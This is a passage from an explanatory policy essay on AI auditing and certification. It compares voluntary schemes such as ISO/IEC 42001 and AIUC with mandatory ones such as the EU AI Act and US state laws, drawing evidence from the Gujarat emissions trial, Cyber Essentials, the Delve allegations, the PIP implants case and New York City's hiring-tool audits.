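The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the Responsible Care studies could provide, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random.

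The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. The plants also had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial.

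### Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic protections against online attacks, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation completes a self-assessment and a certifier reviews it. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that had never held one. In the first group, 82 percent were confident that the scheme's five protections worked against common threats. However, the second group was about as confident in its own security, and certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections anyway.

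The survey responses imply that the scheme mostly recognised companies that were already careful. The respondents may be wrong, since some admitted in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they didn't know about. A survey of opinions can't establish whether certification changed behaviour. The evaluators could have questioned organisations before certification and again a year later, but they chose a quicker comparison.

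Insurance data are more objective. According to DSIT, organisations with the certificate made 80 percent fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. When the evaluation came out, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* gave the difference as 92 percent and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

Lower claim rates among certified companies don't prove that certification changed their behaviour. Suppose careful companies make one claim per 100 policies, careless ones make five, and all the careful companies but none of the careless ones get certified. Certified companies would then make 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones even if certification changed nothing. The protections required for certification do seem to work. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which they guarded against 99 percent of the internet-based weaknesses tested. It is still unclear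 how many companies adopted them because of the certificate.

Fifty-three organisations in the survey were certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 percent said they met only some of the five basic protections. The sample is small, but it suggests that organisations with a certified management system can still lack some basic technical safeguards.

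### The Delve allegations and the French breast implants

An audit can also fail because its evidence is false. In March 2026, an anonymous accuser claimed that Delve, an American start-up that sells software for passing security audits, had supplied fabricated evidence to hundreds of customers. Most of the allegations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Delve's customers include well-known AI start-ups.

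DeepDelver (2026), who works for a former or current customer of Delve, says in *Delve* that the company's software offered customers ready-made records of board meetings and security exercises that had never taken place. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms approved them without real checks. In this account, a salesperson cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification and a security test. The Gujarat auditors also charged less than a real audit would have cost, though a low price doesn't prove fraud.

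Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors issue the reports and are responsible for their opinions, and that it supplied only standard templates. An analysis of leaked documents found almost identical wording in 493 of 494 reports, including the same grammatical errors. Shared templates could explain much of this, but not the further allegation that conclusions were written before the audit period had ended.

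If the allegations are true, hundreds of buyers accepted reports that nobody had properly checked. Either way, a customer who saw only one report could not have noticed that nearly 500 others used the same words, which became visible only when somebody leaked the whole collection.

Mandatory assessment by an officially designated body has failed too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE marking, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. It knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

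A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or test the devices, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The EU's current medical-device law requires surprise audits.

A dishonest AI provider could try the same trick by giving the notified body one model and selling another. Testing the submitted model would not reveal this. The assessor would also have to obtain the version customers use and compare the two.

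### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing so far to a test of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18, or less than 5 percent.

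This number is hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might believe its tool is exempt, or might be breaking the law. It might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and stopped using the tool, in which case the law would have worked without anyone outside the company knowing.

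The published results are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found passed the four-fifths rule, but so did the CV tool before it was retrained. Employers with worse results may have kept them private. The law also doesn't require an employer to do anything if an audit finds a disparity, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

New York City has done little to find employers that break its AI hiring law. In 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, while the city's enforcement agency had found only one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. The comptroller's announcement,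 republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants couldn't help much, since they often didn't know that a tool had screened them.

The audits vary because the law leaves much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect, or whether they must examine the whole hiring decision. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also raise problems with the reliability of the data, the demographic groups covered and the required measures of bias. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest.

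None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer. To find out, researchers would need outcomes for similar applicants before and after the audits, including at employers that the law doesn't cover. The scores for companies' pledges to the White House also lack a comparison, since they measure how much the companies did but not how much they would have done without the pledges.

### Which safeguards would work for AI

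The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for not letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 could adopt this without new technology. An accreditation body could collect the fees and assign each company a certifier at random. But a voluntary scheme that did this could lose customers, because a company that dislikes its assigned certifier can move to a competing scheme. AIUC would have to change more because it has many roles in its own scheme.

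Randomly assigning auditors would do less to make them independent of frontier AI companies. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants. If only three firms are qualified to audit the six companies in the White House accord, all three will hope for future work from the same clients, no matter who assigns them this year.

Repeating part of an audit is also harder for AI than for air pollution. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney about ten days later and measure the same chemicals. An AI company may have updated its model by then, so it would need to keep an exact copy of the version that was audited. Results could also differ by chance. If the CV tool's true error rate is 7 percent, two honest auditors who each test it on a different sample of 400 qualified carers could get results 3.5 percentage points apart. One disagreement would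 therefore be weak evidence against an auditor, but an auditor whose figures were consistently too favourable over many audits would stand out. The proposed overseers of AI auditors could make this comparison if they had the power to order repeat tests.

A management-system audit offers less to re-check, because a second auditor would mostly see the same documents.

Publishing results helps most when outsiders can see what is missing. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because US law required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions. AI has no equivalent requirement, and in New York, for example, nobody has a list of the employers that should have published an audit. The EU's database of high-risk systems will only partly fill this gap, because it will list tools but not the private employers that use them. Publishing all of a certifier's reports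 together, with trade secrets removed, would also make it easier to notice when hundreds of reports contain the same text.

Finally, somebody has to be willing to punish a bad result. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the US nuclear industry inspects its own plants. The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the government regulator, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Like nuclear power, the frontier AI industry has few companies and a shared reputation to protect. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, while AI companies compete fiercely and could gain a great deal if a rival had to stop work. An AI industry body in the United States also couldn't refer its findings to a regulator with the power to order such a shutdown, because none exists.

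## Voluntary and mandatory schemes compared

The company that sells the CV-screening tool can apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at any time. If it brings a new hiring tool to the EU market after 2 December 2027, it will have to complete the AI Act's procedure for employment systems.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU procedure for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that choose to | Every provider that sells such a tool in the EU |
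| What the assessor examines | How the company manages AI, within a scope it chooses | The tool's documentation and design process, and the provider's quality management |
| Who assesses | An outside certifier that the company pays | The provider's own staff |
| When | At any time, then yearly, with renewal after three years | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification |
| Cost | The certifier's fee, plus a management system | €9,000–14,500 per tool by the Commission's 2021 estimate, plus a quality management system |
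| What becomes public | The certificate and its scope | An entry in an EU database |
| What happens on failure | The company gets no certificate but can keep selling | The provider can't lawfully sell the tool, and risks a recall and a fine |
| What a rejected applicant gains | Nothing directly | A right to complain and to ask for an explanation |

If the company completes both routes, an outside auditor will have checked that it has a procedure for bias tests, and its own staff will have judged the results. But the company may not have had anyone independent measure how often the tool rejects returning carers.

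### What each route costs

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, comply with the proposed AI Act. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. The total would be 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. The estimate predates the final Act, and nobody can check it against real spending until the duties begin.

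The quality management system costs much more. A study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the cost for a small business at about €400,000, which is the top of that range plus a year's maintenance. The study's researchers objected that this figure applies only to companies that sell high-risk AI systems and don't already have a quality management system.

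ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable official estimate, because certifiers quote a price for each client. Like a provider under the EU rules, an applicant has to build a management system, which is the expensive part of the EU estimate. The applicant also has to pay an auditor, which a provider that assesses itself doesn't. The voluntary route is therefore cheaper mainly for companies that choose a narrow scope or don't seek certification at all. More thorough checks cost more. AIUC's product certificate costs five to six figures, and Brundage and colleagues expect even their most basic audit of a frontier company to cost $300,000 to $600,000.

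Costs also affect whether companies obey a mandatory scheme. Based on those numbers alone, a hiring company small enough to face a maximum fine of €600,000 would expect to save money by skipping €400,000 of work, unless it thought the chance of that fine was at least two in three. The power to take the tool off the market is probably a greater threat than the fine.

### The case for voluntary schemes

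Voluntary schemes can start sooner than mandatory ones. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and AWS obtained a certificate within a year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's requirements for hiring tools will begin more than six and a half years after that. Voluntary schemes can also change faster. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, which is more often than a legislature could realistically amend a law.

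Voluntary schemes also allow people to learn what works before rules become binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company long asked only for disclosure laws because, in 2023 and 2024, it expected serious dangers but couldn't tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. An early law might therefore have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. In a 2024 statement quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic argued for trying out third-party testing first and using the results to design regulation.

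This is a good argument, but legislators can't learn much from the trials unless somebody publishes the results. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors report to their clients, and AIUC doesn't publish failed tests.

A third advantage of voluntary schemes is that they can apply across borders. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same requirements in Texas and in Tokyo, whereas a law applies only within its jurisdiction. But voluntary schemes can also create a patchwork of different requirements. Faveri and colleagues point to a data set of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and report that companies don't know which ones to follow.

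The US administration is the most powerful opponent of binding rules. Faveri and colleagues report that in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had set policies for the government's use of the technology, and issued one aimed at American dominance in AI. Trump has also issued an executive order against a patchwork of state AI laws, and *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) warns that the administration may try to block such laws in court.

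Trade groups do not support every voluntary scheme. TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed California's SB 813 even though the bill set up a voluntary scheme. It preferred established bodies such as ISO and complained that the bill's original design left industry underrepresented. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the 2026 version unless legislators amended it, arguing that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every industry. That criticism is fair, but both groups were also defending a system in which their members help write the standards.

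### The case for binding rules

A company that expects to fail an assessment won't volunteer for one, but a law covers it anyway and can stop it from selling its product. Three Californian advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, made this argument against SB 813. They wanted legislators to regulate AI like other products that can do substantial harm, instead of rewarding companies for agreeing to oversight.

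By June 2026, Amodei had come to a similar view about the most capable models, arguing that the risks "are clearly here" and comparing such models to aircraft, cars and drugs. Under Amodei's proposal, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks.

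A binding rule would hold back competitors too, which would address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. It would also suit Anthropic better than a newcomer with less money, because Anthropic already does much of this testing. The proposal wouldn't cover the CV tool, since discrimination isn't among the four dangers.

Mandatory schemes can also give rights to the people affected. Colorado's new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it, gives such rights without requiring an assessment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then have wrong personal data corrected and, where commercially reasonable,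 ask a trained person to reconsider.

Colorado's amended law is more useful than any certificate to the woman who returns to work after caring for a parent, because she would learn that a tool had ranked her. Correcting her data wouldn't help, because the gap in her work history is real and the law doesn't require anyone to correct a score. A human reviewer might help her. But each applicant sees only one decision, and the law no longer requires anyone to look for a pattern across 150 decisions. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the state for removing duties that might have revealed such a pattern, including risk management programmes and impact assessments.

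Connecticut's duties for hiring tools, which start in October 2027, also centre on notices and explanations. Marmor and colleagues note that California's privacy rules, by contrast, require a risk assessment. Ideally the carer would have both protections, because individual rights can catch a mistake in her case and an assessment can find the fault that caused it.

### Certificates as a condition of public contracts

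Governments can make a voluntary certificate matter without passing a general law, by refusing to buy from companies that lack one. Since 2014, the UK government has required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials for certain contracts that involve sensitive or personal information. US federal agencies require security authorisation for many of the cloud services they use, under the FedRAMP programme. South Korea's policy is milder, giving certified AI products preference rather than requiring certification.

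The method has limits. A company that sells only to private employers can ignore it, and small suppliers may not be able to afford the certificate. It can also slow down governments. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 892, which would have barred state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had a procurement standard for them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, citing delays and higher costs for important projects (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

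A public buyer also has to ask for the right evidence. If a city requires sellers of hiring tools to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, it will get suppliers with audited procedures but no information about how the tools treat returning carers. It could instead write into the contract that the tool may wrongly reject no more than 8 percent of qualified applicants in any group, and name who will test this. Neither the ISO standard nor the AI Act sets such a limit.

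### Protection from lawsuits

The early version of SB 813 offered companies a much larger reward. The attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have an affirmative defence. Proving that the system was certified at the time would let the defendant escape liability for anything except intentional misconduct.

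The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that companies would meet a heightened standard of care in exchange, producing "a system of less risk than the industry standard". *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, added that the scheme would encourage safety work before an accident, instead of leaving the courts to shape the rules afterwards. It is reasonable to offer companies something in return, because certification costs money and many won't pay for it otherwise.

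The objection was that liability gives companies a reason to be careful. Suppose that after certification, the maker of the hospital's medication tool discovers a fault that will cause $2 million of injuries a year and cost $300,000 to repair. If patients can sue and recover their losses, the repair saves the company $1.7 million in the first year. With a complete defence, the company saves $300,000 by doing nothing. It might still make the repair to protect its reputation or keep its certificate, but the bill's liability defence would have removed its most direct financial reason to do so.

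The California Senate Judiciary Committee noticed that the defence also protected companies that use a certified system. In its example, a company sees serious faults in its certified self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages for negligence from either the company or the developer. Because the defence excluded only intentional misconduct, companies would have had a reason not to look for faults.

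The certifiers' incentives made this worse, because they would have competed for clients and a lenient certificate would have given the same protection as a strict one. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one organisation and couldn't have changed that organisation's plan. Applicants would have audited their own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, stood to gain a role under the bill, since it told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify and counted itself among them.

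The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members also have an interest because they represent injured people, argued that companies didn't need the defence because a court can already consider whether a defendant followed good safety standards. Compliance will already help a company if the certifier's standards are sound, and it shouldn't help otherwise.

The legislature moved towards that position in two steps. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Contrary evidence could overturn the presumption, and unlike the defence, it did not cover companies that use a system. By July 2026 the proposed protection was weaker again, with an audit treated as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case, and the enacted law takes the same approach. In the example of the medication tool, even a presumption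 that failed half the time would leave the company with expected damages of $1 million a year, more than enough to justify the repair. However, the weaker reward may attract few companies.

Connecticut's SB 5, signed on 29 May 2026, lets companies that use AI apply to the state's consumer protection department for a safe harbour. Participants are presumed to comply with consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to Marmor and colleagues. The state will also run a pilot with up to five approved verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, which promoted the pilot, says that verified companies will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, and that researchers at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results. That evaluation could be more valuable than the pilot's certificates, particularly if it includes companies that didn't take part.

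### State laws that refer to NIST or ISO/IEC 42001

Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, compares how state laws use voluntary frameworks. The Colorado entry below includes the later repeal.

| State | Legal weight |
|---|---|
| Colorado | The 2024 act required deployers to run a risk programme in line with NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework, and offered a defence to companies that did. The state repealed it in May 2026 |
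| Texas | A company that finds its own violation by internal review has a defence if it substantially follows a NIST profile or another recognised framework |
| Montana | Companies that use AI in critical infrastructure need a risk framework that considers outside standards |
| California | Frontier developers must disclose whether and how far they use national and international standards |
| New York | Frontier developers must disclose how they handle such standards |

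None of these five laws makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of legal protection. Colorado's original law came closest to giving the standard legal force. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a deployer could show "reasonable care" under that law by running a programme consistent with NIST's framework. Legislators replaced the law before its duties took effect.

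The defence in the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) covers only violations that a company discovers itself. A company that discovers one by testing or through a complaint is protected without following any framework. Following the NIST profile, which concerns generative AI, only adds internal review to the ways of discovering a violation that qualify. The defence can save a company a lot of money, since the penalty for a violation it can't cure is $80,000 to $200,000. But it would rarely matter to the CV tool's maker, because the Texas law prohibits only intentional discrimination, and unequal results alone don't prove intent under that law.

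A different Connecticut provision would matter more. Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup* reports that courts and the state's human rights commission would consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, when assessing liability for discrimination. The company would therefore have a reason to test how its tool treats returning carers, whether or not it has a certificate.

Standards can also matter in court even when no AI law mentions them. Judges often accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves, without treating them as conclusive. Fryc's description of NIST's framework as a de facto legal requirement seems premature, because the rulings cited on the standard of care involve a school district and a cruise line. Those rulings mainly help predict how courts will treat AI cases. Fryc also cites car makers that followed industry standards and still faced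 punitive damages, in one case because the company knew of a remaining danger and didn't warn anyone. A certificate holder that ignores a known fault could face the same outcome.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious mixture of voluntary and mandatory elements in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcomes companies must achieve and license private regulators to enforce them. Every company covered by the law would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

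The government might set a limit of 8 percent on wrongful rejections by hiring tools. One regulator might test each tool on invented CVs, and another might have recruiters re-read a sample of real rejections. Companies would prefer whichever regulator was cheaper or less disruptive, and the government could do its own spot checks to see whether either was approving tools that exceeded the limit.

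This design combines the coverage of a law with some of the speed of a private scheme, but here too companies may prefer the least demanding regulator. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses a game-theory model to study how a government should pay the regulators. It finds that paying them only when they catch unsafe companies works badly, because companies adapt to the regulators' methods and the regulators lose their reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment from those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

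To oversee private regulators, the government has to find out what they missed. It could do this for hiring tools by repeating tests. For the disasters that worry Amodei, there may be no failures to count until it is too late, so the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise it hoped to get from them.

Hadfield praised Connecticut's pilot as a working version of the model, but both it and California's scheme lack the compulsory part. The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan is much closer to the original idea because it would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier. Amodei lists regulatory markets as one way to organise the proposed tests.

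### Whether voluntary schemes lead to binding rules

Supporters of voluntary certification often present it as a first step towards law, while critics suspect that it gives politicians an excuse to do nothing, and there are historical examples of both.

American stockbroking supports the first view. A 1938 law let brokers form associations to police their own members, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main association began in 1939, and in 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public. Its successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), now writes and enforces rules for the industry. The Reason Foundation treats FINRA as a model but also as a warning, because a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA in 2024 over the expulsion of a brokerage without adequate government oversight. AI certifiers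 could face similar lawsuits if they gradually gain the power to exclude companies from a market.

The history of online privacy supports critics who argue that voluntary schemes can delay legislation. In July 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission advised Congress against a general privacy law for the time being, citing progress in self-regulation, including seals such as TRUSTe's. A year later it surveyed websites again and found a privacy seal on only 8 percent of a random sample. It then asked for legislation, but its new leadership dropped the request in 2001. Congress passed no general privacy law in the quarter-century after the 1999 report. The seals gave the regulator a reason to wait when it might have acted, though they were not the only cause, since companies also lobbied against a law.

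From the start, brokers regulated themselves under a statute, and a public agency could overrule them, so Congress could later extend an existing system. The privacy seal programs had no such supervisor, and a website could operate without a seal.

AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks became the basis for laws in California, New York and the EU, and Illinois then added compulsory audits with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Colorado, by contrast, legislators wrote NIST's ready-made voluntary framework into law but removed it two years later, after pressure from industry and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI.
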